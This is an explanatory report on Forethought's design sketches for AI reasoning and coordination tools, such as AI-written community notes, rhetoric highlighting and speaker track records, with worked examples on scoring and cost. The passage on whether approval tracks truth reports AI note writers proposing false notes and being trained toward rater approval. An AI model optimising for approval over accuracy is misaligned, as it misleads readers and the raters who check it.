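# Forethought's design sketches for AI tools that support reasoning and coordination

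## What the design sketches are and where they came from

Forethought is a non-profit that studies how humanity might handle the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. According to its *Donate* page, its researchers published more than twenty papers in their first year, including work on how a small group could use AI to seize power and on how likely an "intelligence explosion" is, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI development. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Forethought published more practical work, consisting of four sets of "design sketches" and an overview, which describe 19 tools that present or near-future AI could power. Some of the tools would help people judge what to believe or do, while others would help groups anticipate what is coming and reach agreements.

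Forethought's overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), argues that humanity is building an epoch-defining technology with very little foresight and may get through, but only by luck. Forethought therefore wants AI itself to provide better ways to reason and coordinate while there is still time to use them. It hopes the sketches will help readers picture such tools and prompt builders to start making them.

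### Authors, dates and contents

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lizka Vaintrob and Oly Sourbut wrote the first set, and Rose Hadshar joined them from January 2026. Cotton-Barratt is a research consultant with a doctorate in mathematics who previously worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to his Forethought page. Vaintrob and Sourbut had also written with him about the reasoning behind the series.

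The first set, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), appeared on 25 December 2025. It covers collective epistemics, where "epistemics" means how people and groups form beliefs and decide what to trust. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) followed on 29 January 2026 and covers personal tools, which Forethought calls "angels-on-the-shoulder". The overview came out on 5 February. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness, which means an accurate view of one's situation and where it may lead, came out on 10 February. The last set, on coordination, appeared on 5 April.

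| Cluster | Tool | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Collective epistemics | Community notes for everything | Show short context beside misleading content anywhere on the web, where a broad range of readers would find it helpful |
| | Rhetoric highlighting | Flag sentences that persuade but mislead, or that misstate a cited work |
| | Reliability tracking | Show how well a public figure's past claims, predictions and promises held up |
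| | Epistemic virtue evals | Test AI systems for calibration, bias, flattery and manipulation, and publish the rankings |
| | Provenance tracing | Follow a claim back to the evidence or judgement beneath it |
| Angels-on-the-shoulder | Aligned recommender systems | Pick content that users will still be glad of weeks later |
| | Personalised learning systems | Build a curriculum around one person's gaps and fit it into their routine |
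| | Deep briefing | Prepare the facts and trade-offs for a decision, as a chief of staff would |
| | Reflection scaffolding | Ask probing questions, like a Socratic coach |
| | Guardian angels | Run in the background and warn before a likely regret |
| Strategic awareness | Ambient superforecasting | Answer questions about the future with probabilities as good as those of the best human forecasters |
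| | Scenario planning on tap | Simulate many ways a situation could unfold |
| | Automated OSINT | Analyse open-source (publicly available) intelligence to explain what actors are doing and why |
| Coordination tech | Fast facilitation | Find a group's points of agreement and dispute |
| | Automated negotiation | Bargain on behalf of each party, with a neutral system in the middle |
| | Arbitrarily easy arbitration | Settle disputes quickly and cheaply |
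| | Background networking ("magic network" in the overview) | Introduce people who would gain from knowing each other |
| | Structured transparency for democratic accountability | Let citizens check on institutions without exposing sensitive data |
| | Confidential monitoring and verification | Check that parties keep a deal without revealing their secrets |

Forethought groups all six coordination tools together in the April set, but its overview puts arbitration and the last two tools in the table under a separate heading, "assurance and privacy".

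### What a sketch contains

Each sketch follows much the same plan. It describes the finished tool from the user's point of view, explains how it might work "under the hood", assesses its feasibility, and lists possible starting projects. In the sketch of ambient superforecasting, for example, the user types a loose question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The software turns this into several questions precise enough to have a definite answer, looks up how often similar things have happened before, searches for current information, estimates probabilities, and puts the result into plain language. Forethought considers a basic version feasible already, but thinks a very good one would need better predictions and explanations. The suggested starting projects include a tool that only collects comparable past cases and a platform that generates test questions automatically.

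A sketch is closer to a product brief than a research paper. It reports no trial of the tool it describes, and its cost figures are quick, rough estimates.

In a footnote to the overview, Forethought writes that it has not ranked the tools by priority, that it is probably missing good ideas and including some weak ones, that the boundaries between tools and between clusters are fuzzy, and that it deliberately made the sketches over-specific to make them concrete. It expects that in some cases the technologies that make most sense will look quite different from the sketches. An objection to one detail, such as a browser widget, may therefore leave the underlying proposal untouched, which also makes the proposals hard to refute.

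The January set is also labelled a "rough research note", which Forethought uses to signal lower confidence in the methods and conclusions. In the February set, Forethought warns that the forecasting and intelligence tools could help unsavoury actors as much as everyone else, or more. It thinks the tools would do good overall, but describes this as a judgement call worth revisiting. Forethought left the risks of the December set's tools for a later article. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt published a piece on the good and bad effects of AI on epistemics on 12 April 2026, a week after the series ended.

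### Language models, tokens and calibration

Nearly every sketch uses a language model, an AI system that has learned to read and write from a vast amount of text. Everyday chatbots run on such models. Developers can also write software that calls a model thousands of times an hour, so one can imagine a program that checks every sentence on a page.

Providers charge for those calls by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. In the December set, Forethought guesses that a model might produce 1,000 tokens to think about one post on X and draft a note on it, at a cost of one to ten cents, or $10 to $100 per million tokens. Much of that output is the model's working, which providers charge for even though readers don't see it. The price per token therefore determines whether a tool can run separately for each reader or only once, with many readers sharing the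 result.

Cost and trust in the output are both constraints. For tools that give probabilities, trust depends on calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all questions, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

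Suppose seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 70% every time gets 0.09 on each of the seven and 0.49 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.21. One who said 90% every time averages 0.25, the same as someone who said 50% every time, so the overconfidence has cancelled the benefit of correctly judging the events more likely than not.

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected score for stating *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Skill requires more than calibration. A forecaster who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 20% to the three that did not would score 0.019, far better than the perfectly calibrated forecaster who could not tell the ten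 questions apart.

Forethought proposes proper scoring rules as one test of AI systems. It concedes that language models are currently inconsistent in their calibration and often fail to detect when a question lies outside what they have learned. Some of the most important questions lie outside it, because past frequencies provide little information about them.

### The argument behind the series

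The case for building such tools developed over about sixteen months. Lukas Finnveden made an early version of it in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024). He expects AI eventually to do most of the work of finding things out and passing them on, so how well it does this will affect what decision-makers believe. He also thinks most of the risk of AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because hardly anyone in power wants a takeover but many underestimate its likelihood. His own probability of a takeover would more than halve if he thought people would hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. This is a personal estimate not based on a model, but it explains why someone worried about AI takeover would work on forecasting tools.

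Finnveden's second step is to argue that early choices have lasting effects, since a large effect can still be beyond anyone's influence. People with poor methods of inquiry struggle to tell which methods are better, so bad methods persist, and good ones may too. People also find it easier to back a powerful new method before they learn that it contradicts their views. He can imagine leading AI companies either working steadily on forecasting and strategic analysis or devoting nearly everything to technical research. He admits that being able to imagine both might only reflect his own ignorance, and he considers this step less solid than the first.

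Finnveden then distinguishes "understanding", which includes forecasting, policy and philosophy, from "building", which includes coding and biological research. He suspects, but is not confident, that it would be better for AI to be strong at understanding relative to building, since new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands. He thinks it is possible to advance one without the other because they call for somewhat different methods. Building usually gets clearer feedback from reality, suits precise mathematical models, divides more easily into specialised parts and arouses less political bias. Work on the difficulties specific to understanding should therefore help understanding more than building. One example is AI that writes forecasting questions, has other AI systems answer them, and checks the answers against later news.

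Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt broadened the claim in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025). The paper names three groups of applications that could reduce existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The groups are tools for epistemics, tools for coordination, and tools aimed at one particular risk, such as systems that screen for dangerous viruses. The design sketches developed from the first two groups.

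Its central argument is that a small change in timing can have a large effect if it changes which capability comes first. If a dangerous capability will arrive in thirty months and the matching defence in thirty-three, bringing the defence forward by two months shortens the exposure, and bringing it forward by four removes it. During rapid progress, a few months may separate quite different levels of capability. The timing of obviously profitable applications may be movable by weeks or months, and that of neglected ones by many months or even years. Forethought does not claim that anyone could move a key application by decades.

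The paper also describes ways to help develop such tools. People can collect specialised data, write good tests for the task, and improve the scaffolding, which is the software around a model that gives it tools and breaks its work into steps. They can also persuade whoever controls computing power to spend it on the right applications, or clear obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, such as a clumsy interface. Most of the starting points in the later sketches apply these methods to particular tools. They include a benchmark for flattery, a dataset of how professional coaches respond, and a browser extension. Forethought suggests that around 30% of people working on existential risk should make this work their focus now.

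Forethought reports that this research informed a fellowship call by the Future of Life Foundation. But *AI Tools for Existential Security* acknowledges that the same foundation had supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the paper. The fellowship therefore shows that a backer stayed interested, but it is weak evidence of demand from outside.

A week before the first sketches, on 18 December 2025, Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Sourbut published Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* It compares three paths that differ in which big change AI brings first. On one, AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off a sudden intelligence explosion. On another, AI drives rapid growth across the economy before an intelligence explosion. On the third, "epistemics first", AI becomes part of how people find information, decide and coordinate. People then face the later shocks with better judgement,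 or with worse judgement if the AI systems mislead them. Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Sourbut believe that people can influence the order, and that epistemic changes would generally be good to have early.

Forethought grants that it makes sense for everyone to concentrate on superintelligent systems if progress is too fast for other tools to spread first, or if today's safety researchers have unusual leverage in that scenario. It argues against the first condition, saying that current systems already seem close to what important changes would require, that technology seldom advances in large jumps, and that adoption can be quick once quality is good enough. It also argues against the second, saying that today's researchers are often badly placed to help in a sudden intelligence explosion, and that later generations can work on later transitions, while only people aware of the early ones can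 shape those. Most of the case for the sketches fails if the interval between useful epistemic tools and superintelligence is very short. Forethought does not call the opposing view clearly wrong, and it is more confident that the order in which capabilities arrive matters than that epistemic tools will come first.

### Whether a head start lasts

The three texts share the idea that people can bring useful applications forward relative to dangerous ones. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) places this idea within "differential technological development", the policy of speeding up safety-increasing technology relative to risky technology, and relates it to "def/acc", or defensive acceleration. The approach is appealing partly because one team can speed up a technology by itself, whereas slowing one down tends to require many others to agree.

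Forethought expects a negotiation tool to have very little effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives, though some people worry that any push on AI applications hastens it. Forethought thinks the tool would add a little hype and investment but also draw some talent away from core AI research. Automating research is different because the methods may carry over to AI development itself, and in the appendices Forethought treats any such speed-up as a downside to weigh against the benefit.

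The more serious doubt is that the head start will disappear. Companies may build the valuable applications anyway, or stop building them once a non-profit does, so the non-profit adds little to the total. Later AI systems may reproduce a year of work for almost nothing. The underlying technology may also change, as when deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete. Finnveden shares this concern and cites the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that exploit more computing power tend to overtake those built on human expertise. Forethought answers that a temporary lead can still matter if it comes at a critical moment, and advises choosing work that the market neglects or that AI will be slow to automate.

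That answer is reasonable, but the sketches' feasibility sections repeatedly rely on models becoming cheaper and more reliable, and the same trend makes a tool built today easy to rebuild later. Market neglect may also mean that few people want the tool. The estimate of how many months anyone could gain is a judgement, not a measurement from past cases.

Cheaper models cannot supply a track record as easily. A forecasting service that began publishing in 2026 would have three years of scored predictions by 2029, while a better rival launched that year would have none. The rival could try to catch up by "forecasting" past events from old data, but Finnveden notes that it is hard to keep out later information, since even an old news article may contain an update written after the event.

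## December 2025: notes and highlights on misleading text

The first sketch in the December set builds on a system that X began as a pilot in 2021. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context to it. Other volunteers rate each note, and X displays it under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Forethought proposes extending this system to the whole web and having AI write the notes, so that corrections reach readers before a false claim has spread widely.

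Rhetoric highlighting, the second sketch, deals with persuasion that misleads without stating a falsehood. A writer might quote selectively, use a loaded word, or cite a paper that doesn't support the point. Volunteers rarely write notes about such minor problems, but a highlighting tool could check every sentence.

### How X decides which notes to show

If X simply counted votes, whichever political camp turned up in greater numbers could decide which corrections appear. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced a scoring model meant to prevent this. The explainer *Understanding Birdwatch* gives its formula for predicting how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

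*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ·*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is this rater's leniency. The product *f*ᵤ·*f*ₙ represents viewpoint, and is positive when the note suits the rater's side and negative when it suits the other side. The last term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain. X shows a note if its *i*ₙ is high enough.

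The software finds the values that best fit the whole record of ratings, without any labels for who is on which side. Li and Bakker note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) that the resulting viewpoint number lines up closely with left and right in politics.

Suppose 80 right-leaning and 20 left-leaning people rate two notes as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0). The right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1, everyone is equally lenient, and *μ* is 0.3.

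| | Helpful, right-leaning raters | Helpful, left-leaning raters | Helpful, all raters | *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.20 |
| Note B | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.425 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0.9 and 0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0.1, so *i*ₙ is 0.2 and *f*ₙ is 0.4. The two notes would tie in a simple vote count. With a cut-off of 0.4 for *i*ₙ, X would show only note B.

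The real calculation also includes a penalty that pulls *i*ₙ towards zero. The penalty stays the same size however many ratings a note has, so it matters most for notes with few. If people rate a note 0.5 higher than the other terms predict, and the penalty has the weight of five ratings, the estimate is 0.25 after five ratings and 0.45 after fifty. A note that arrives late, when fewer people are still looking at the post, will tend to score lower even if it is just as good.

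Nothing in the formula depends on whether the note is true.

### AI writers on X

Under Forethought's proposal, AI systems would draft the notes and attach a longer, sourced report for anyone who wants it. Classifiers (models that sort things into categories) would predict whether a broad range of readers would find a note helpful, so the note could go up before many people had rated it. The predictions would vary by site because sites have different readers. Browser software would then place the note beside the claim.

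X had already admitted its first AI writer on 2 September 2025, nearly four months before the sketch. In November, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism identified eight AI accounts that wrote 5–10% of the notes the public saw each day, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that one of them, under the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle, had become the most prolific contributor, human or AI. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to the news site Indicator.

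The largest AI writer, called the Community Writer, belongs to X's own Community Notes team. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The system collects posts that users have requested a note on or questioned in other ways, such as by asking X's chatbot Grok if they are true. A model then filters these posts by predicting which will end up with an approved note. Two versions of Grok research the remaining posts and draft up to three notes each.

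Other models try to reject the drafts. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, another compares it with 200 recent notes that succeeded or failed, and a third checks screenshots of the cited pages against the post. Once a note is up for rating, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

X therefore already predicts approval, much as Forethought suggests. But it uses the predictions only to choose which notes to show raters, who still decide what the public sees. In Forethought's design, a note could reach the public on the basis of a prediction, with readers' reactions as a later check.

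In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. It seems to add notes more than it displaces human ones. Of the posts with an approved note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal. These are X's own figures, but it publishes the underlying data and has released the writer's code.

### Whether the AI notes are better

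Two independent studies seem to disagree about whether X shows AI-written notes more often than human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the policy think tank R Street Institute, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 written by 24 AI accounts. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that humans wrote on the same posts. X showed 13.07% of these AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones.

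The two studies covered different sets of human notes, which probably explains much of the gap. R Street Institute counted all human notes, including a great many warnings about cryptocurrency spam, which AI writers mostly don't address. Li and Bakker looked only at posts that users had already flagged and that their AI writer had judged worth a note. Their AI writer also started late, because X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. As a result, on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, so the penalty in the scoring model counted against the AI notes.

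After Li and Bakker corrected for this, the AI notes had a small advantage. In individual ratings, politically central raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, but the difference in how many would have qualified for display was not statistically significant. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest.

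AI notes were no quicker to win approval. R Street Institute found no significant difference in the time from submission to first verdict, with a median of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. The wait before a note is written can be even longer. Miller and colleagues report that posts in the feed open to every AI writer, which requires the most requests from users, had a median age of about ten hours. In the largest feed, which X reserves for writers with a good record, the median was about three hours, and a tenth of posts arrived within nine minutes.

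This is a problem for Forethought's hope of correcting a claim before it goes viral. Miller and colleagues cite an estimate that reposts fall by 46% after X attaches a note. Most of the delay in attaching one now comes from waiting for people to flag posts and rate notes. Letting a classifier publish the note could remove that wait, which faster drafting can't do.

X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted "collaborative notes" and revised them using raters' suggestions. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed all 19,146 versions up to early May. The suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. Yet X displayed these notes less often than notes written by humans or AI alone, and De and colleagues identify a shortage of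 participants as a key reason.

The most consistent complaint about AI notes is that they weren't needed. R Street Institute found this objection in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, compared with 42.4% on human notes. One AI note correctly identified the origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke. The developer nathanpmyoung reported in *World's First AI Community Note* that his notes got over 700,000 views in three weeks. But according to R Street Institute, his first version produced far too many mediocre or bad notes, and he later added a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric. A tool that ran on every website would have to handle many more jokes and opinions than one used only on posts people have already questioned.

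### Whether approval tracks truth

Forethought's classifiers would predict whether readers will approve of a note, so the tool depends on readers approving of notes that are true. Some support comes from a 2024 study, cited by Miller and colleagues, in which Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But the study covers a single subject with plenty of authoritative sources, and it predates AI writers.

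Raters also stop some errors. In October 2025, Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note claiming that MSNBC's video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. The video was current. The note never won approval, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post he later deleted. CJR also describes an AI note written as if Donald Trump's presidency had ended for good in January 2021, which raters kept from the public too. A classifier that published notes before people had rated them would have to catch such mistakes itself. If it were trained only on what readers like, it might well publish a false note that had a neutral tone and respectable links.

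Li and Bakker's data give another reason for doubt. Raters can tag a note with reasons for their rating, and they credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes on the same posts (58.2% to 51.2%). They were also less likely to call the AI notes argumentative or biased. But among raters with some objection, 24.0% tagged the AI notes as incorrect and 22.6% the human ones, not a significant difference. So the AI notes' extra approval came with better perceived tone and sourcing, but not with fewer perceived errors. The tags record only raters' impressions, so they can't establish how accurate either group of notes was.

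The gap could grow as AI writers get better at winning approval. X trains one of its writing models on what people have found helpful and filters its drafts by predicted helpfulness. It also lets AI writers submit more notes as their hit rate rises, from 50 a day at 10% to 500 a day at 20%. The hit rate is a writer's approvals minus rejections, as a share of its notes. These practices discourage mistakes only when raters notice them.

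Accurate notes can fail too. Separate Tow Center reporting for CJR describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs, and that raters found helpful within about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and after about a day the note lost its "helpful" status. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other. Even without a campaign, an accurate note that only one side rates as helpful will usually stay hidden.

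It is also unclear how well anyone can predict approval. In June 2026, after all its filtering, the Community Writer won approval on only 7.9% to 10.5% of the posts it submitted notes for, depending on which of the four main feeds they came from. If X had displayed every note that passed the filters, roughly nine in ten of those posts would have carried a note that raters never approved. These rates understate how good the predictions are, because many notes received too few ratings to get a verdict. R Street Institute found that 88.8% of the AI notes that did get a verdict got a favourable one, but that figure overstates their success, since it leaves out notes that X blocked because their support came from one side.

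In a better test, independent fact-checkers would grade a sample of notes without seeing the ratings. This would show whether predicted approval separates true notes from equally well-written false ones. Until someone runs this test, X's arrangement seems safer than Forethought's, though slower.

### Highlighting rhetoric, step by step

Forethought divides rhetoric highlighting into five steps. An invented sentence from a newspaper column can serve as an example: "Everyone knows the bus lane has killed trade on the high street, and a university study proves it."

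1. The software breaks the text into explicit and implied claims. Here they are that trade has collapsed, that the bus lane caused it, that a study proves this, and that no sensible person disagrees.
2. It retrieves the relevant passages of the cited work, along with other background. Suppose the study found lower sales across the whole town and did not look at the bus lane.
3. Classifiers look for particular kinds of problem. They might label "everyone knows" as pressure to conform and the reference to the study as a misrepresented citation.
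4. The software estimates how much each problem matters. The citation matters a lot, because the argument rests on it, whereas "everyone knows" is a common flourish.
5. It chooses what to show, based on severity, how clearly it can explain the problem, and whether it has already flagged the same thing in the piece. The reader might see only the citation underlined, with a one-line explanation and a link to the passage.

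Readers could hide whole categories of flags. Writers could run the same software on a draft, as programmers use tools that flag likely mistakes in code. This version seems easier to get right, because writers know what their sentences mean and can dismiss a bad suggestion before anyone else sees it.

X already uses methods similar to the third and second steps. A small model called ClaimOpinion, trained on raters' tags and verdicts, predicts whether people will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. X uses it to screen new AI writers. The Community Writer's screenshot check resembles a citation checker. If a note says a picture is old, the source must contain that exact picture. Miller and colleagues evaluate the Community Writer as a whole and don't give a separate error rate for this check. Notes are also short and follow a standard form, whereas a newspaper column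 may be ironic or quote a view to reject it.

False alarms could easily outnumber the useful flags. Suppose someone reads 600 sentences in an hour, of which 30 are misleading. A detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce 24 correct flags and about 28 mistaken ones. If it wrongly flags only 1% of the others, it will produce about 6 mistaken flags. AI note writers often correct jokes, so the 1% rate may be hard to reach for tone and insinuation.

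Citations look like a better place to start, because a claim can be compared with the text it cites. Forethought suggests a button that checks whether the paper really says what the writer claims and puts the two passages side by side, so readers can judge for themselves. The checker needs access to the full source, though, and it shows only whether the writer reported the source fairly, so it won't catch errors in the source itself.

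### What the two tools would cost

Forethought thinks its guess of 1,000 tokens per post on X is probably within a factor of ten of the truth. This widens its estimated cost per post from 1–10 cents to 0.1–100 cents. For a post with 10,000 readers, even a dollar is only a hundredth of a cent per reader.

The working system on X suggests that the 1,000-token figure is low. The Community Writer may draft six notes for one post, and the check against 200 recent notes runs five times for each draft. If those recent notes average 36 words, as Li and Bakker's did, the model reads about 9,500 tokens of old notes each time. In the largest feed, the Community Writer also examined about 123 posts for every note approved. At Forethought's one to ten cents per post, each displayed note would cost roughly $1.20 to $12. A platform could easily afford that, but it is more of a burden for outsiders. Li and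 Bakker's budget for model use determined how many notes they could write.

For highlighting, Forethought imagines someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page. Five model calls per sentence, at 1,000 tokens per call, would use 3 million tokens an hour. Forethought puts the cost at at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars.

The total depends heavily on how many of those tokens the model reads and how many it writes, because providers usually charge more for output. Prices differ between models and keep changing, so this example assumes round figures of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. If each call reads 800 tokens and writes 200, the hour costs $2.40 for input and $3.00 for output, or $5.40 in total. If the model does more reasoning, reading 200 tokens and writing 800, the total is $12.60.

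| Readers sharing each analysis | 800 tokens in, 200 out | 200 tokens in, 800 out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.40 | $12.60 |
| 10 | $0.54 | $1.26 |
| 1,000 | about half a cent | about 1.3 cents |

Sharing makes popular articles almost free to check, but it doesn't reduce the cost of checking emails, drafts and obscure pages. At the lower total, one page costs 18 cents. If 27 of the 30 pages each have a thousand readers and the other three are private, this reader would pay about half a cent in total for the popular pages and 54 cents for the private ones. If one call screened every sentence and the other four ran only on the most suspicious tenth, the average would fall from 5 calls per sentence to 1.4 and the private pages would cost about 15 cents, though the tool would miss whatever the first call missed.

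## December 2025: track records of speakers and origins of claims

The third sketch in the December set, reliability tracking, concerns the people and organisations behind texts. It would let readers see how a speaker's earlier statements turned out. Forethought argues that public debate often rewards confidence more than accuracy. For example, pundits whose bold predictions fail just make new ones, politicians promise the impossible because they expect voters to forget, and chief executives can exaggerate what their AI does because the hype will fade before anyone holds them to account.

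Provenance tracing, the last sketch in the set, deals with claims whose support readers can't easily inspect. A news article may contain a few links that lead to little further detail. Academic citations can be almost as hard to use. *A Full Epistemic Stack*, an essay by Future of Life Foundation staff, points out that a citation may send the reader to a whole book to support one small claim, often with some nuance lost.

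### From statements to a rating

Reliability tracking would work in four steps:

1. The software compiles a database of a person's public statements.
2. It takes a sample, dates each claim and sorts the claims into facts, predictions and promises.
3. A language model checks facts against primary sources, predictions against what happened, and promises against whether the speaker kept them on time.
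4. The software combines the scores into a separate rating for each type of claim. It can also look for patterns by topic, such as an executive who describes existing products accurately but overpromises on launch dates.

A browser widget would show the ratings, with a warning for unreliable speakers, and let users inspect or change the scoring method. Even sorting the claims takes some judgement, because "Waiting lists will fall by a third by 2028" is a prediction from a commentator but closer to a promise from the health minister.

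dschnurr (2025) released a working version that tracks predictions on 8 December 2025, just before the sketch appeared. It covers the *All-In Podcast*, on which four technology investors discuss business and politics. The system transcribes the episodes, identifies the speakers and extracts each prediction with the exact quotation and topic tags. A language model then searches the web and gives a verdict on each prediction, with citations. The developer built the system by instructing an AI coding tool in English, which supports Forethought's view that the technology is more or less ready.

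Most hosts did little better than a coin flip. David Friedberg had the best record overall, while David Sacks did best on AI. Jason Calacanis improved from 40% correct in 2020 to 68% in 2025. To check for bias, dschnurr had two models, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4.1, grade the predictions, and they agreed on 89% of the right-or-wrong verdicts. When they disagreed, one must have been wrong, so their average error rate is at least 5.5%. It could be much higher, because both models search the same web and may make the same mistakes. Someone would have to grade a sample by hand to find out.

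### Vague claims and disputed facts

Many public statements are too vague to be simply true or false. Forethought's best guess is to score each plausible reading for truth and average the scores, weighted by how likely each reading is. Suppose a mayor says, "We built 1,000 homes last year." The software assigns a 70% probability to "built" including offices converted into flats, and 30% to it meaning new buildings only. If the total reaches 1,000 only with the conversions, the claim scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

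With weights of 40% and 60%, the same claim would score 0.4, even though the facts about the housing are the same. The mayor's critics and supporters would both have reason to argue over the weights. The software should also interpret predictions using only what people knew at the time, because hindsight may make one reading seem more natural than it was.

Averaging also fails to distinguish ten claims like the mayor's from a mix of seven plainly true claims and three plainly false ones, since both average 0.7. Early work on *Truthful AI*, a paper about truthfulness standards for AI systems, included a draft rule for "counting microlies" that addresses this. The rule takes the amount by which each statement falls short of fully true and raises it to a power, with four as a best guess. Four statements that are each 75% true then count for about 0.016 in total, while one definitely false statement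 counts for 1, even though the original shortfalls add up to 1 in both cases.

By that rule, ten claims like the mayor's would count for only 0.08, which might encourage speakers to be ambiguous on purpose. A tracker could publish the shares of clear falsehoods and ambiguous claims separately, so that it wouldn't have to choose a power.

When facts are disputed, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources they trust, marking claims as controversial, or both. If users choose the sources, a politician's supporters can choose ones that clear him, and people no longer all see the same rating. The "controversial" label keeps a common rating but can let speakers avoid a bad one, since an organised group can make almost any fact controversial. A tracker could reasonably start with statements about matters that have an agreed record, such as votes, budgets and product launches.

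### How the choice of claims changes a rating

A hypothetical politician has made 400 checkable claims: 300 factual statements, 95% of which are true; 60 predictions, half of which came true; and 40 promises, 30% of which she kept. The table shows her overall rating under three ways of picking about 100 of these claims, assuming each type is as accurate in the sample as in the full record.

| How the software picks claims | Facts | Predictions | Promises | Overall rating |
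|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 75 | 15 | 10 | 82% |
| Equally from each type | 33 | 33 | 33 | 58% |
| By press coverage | 20 | 40 | 40 | 51% |

Forethought's separate ratings for each type remove this problem between types, but not within them. The *All-In* database credits Calacanis with predicting in December 2024 that Sacks would return to the show, which he did the following month. It marks a prediction about inflation as inconclusive, because that one may take a decade to settle. A record compiled this way will favour claims that are easy to check and can be settled soon.

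A speaker's accuracy score is noisy when it is based on few claims. If a speaker is right 80% of the time, a random sample of 100 claims will usually give a score within 8 points of 80%. With ten claims on one topic, the margin is about 25 points. Calacanis's 28-point improvement would be hard to explain by luck if the system had graded 50 of his predictions in each of the two years, but if it had graded only 20 in each, luck could plausibly explain it.

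Even a large random sample doesn't show how difficult the predictions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a hit rate of 85% means nothing by itself, since anyone can be right every time by predicting that the sun will rise. It recommends comparing forecasters with each other. This works well in a tournament, where everyone answers the same questions, but less well for pundits, who choose their own.

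The annual State of AI Report (2026) grades its own past predictions, and the results show why track records are hard to score. Of 59 predictions from its 2018 to 2024 editions, it counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. That is 53% if partial hits count for nothing and 59% if they count for half. The ten predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, which is 20% or 45% under the same two rules. The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because most of its predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. That argument is sound, since someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well and be of no use.

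A tracker could account for how hard each prediction was by estimating how likely the event looked when the person spoke. Someone who gets four right out of ten predictions that each had a 10% chance has done far better than someone who gets nine right out of ten that each had a 90% chance. The estimates would have to come from markets or forecasting software, so a good tracker of pundits depends on good forecasts.

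Pundits also seldom state probabilities. If the software treats "will" as 100%, a person who is right 68% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.32, worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. The software could instead infer a rough probability from phrases such as "I'd be surprised if", but speakers could dispute that judgement too.

### Gaming, trust and lawsuits

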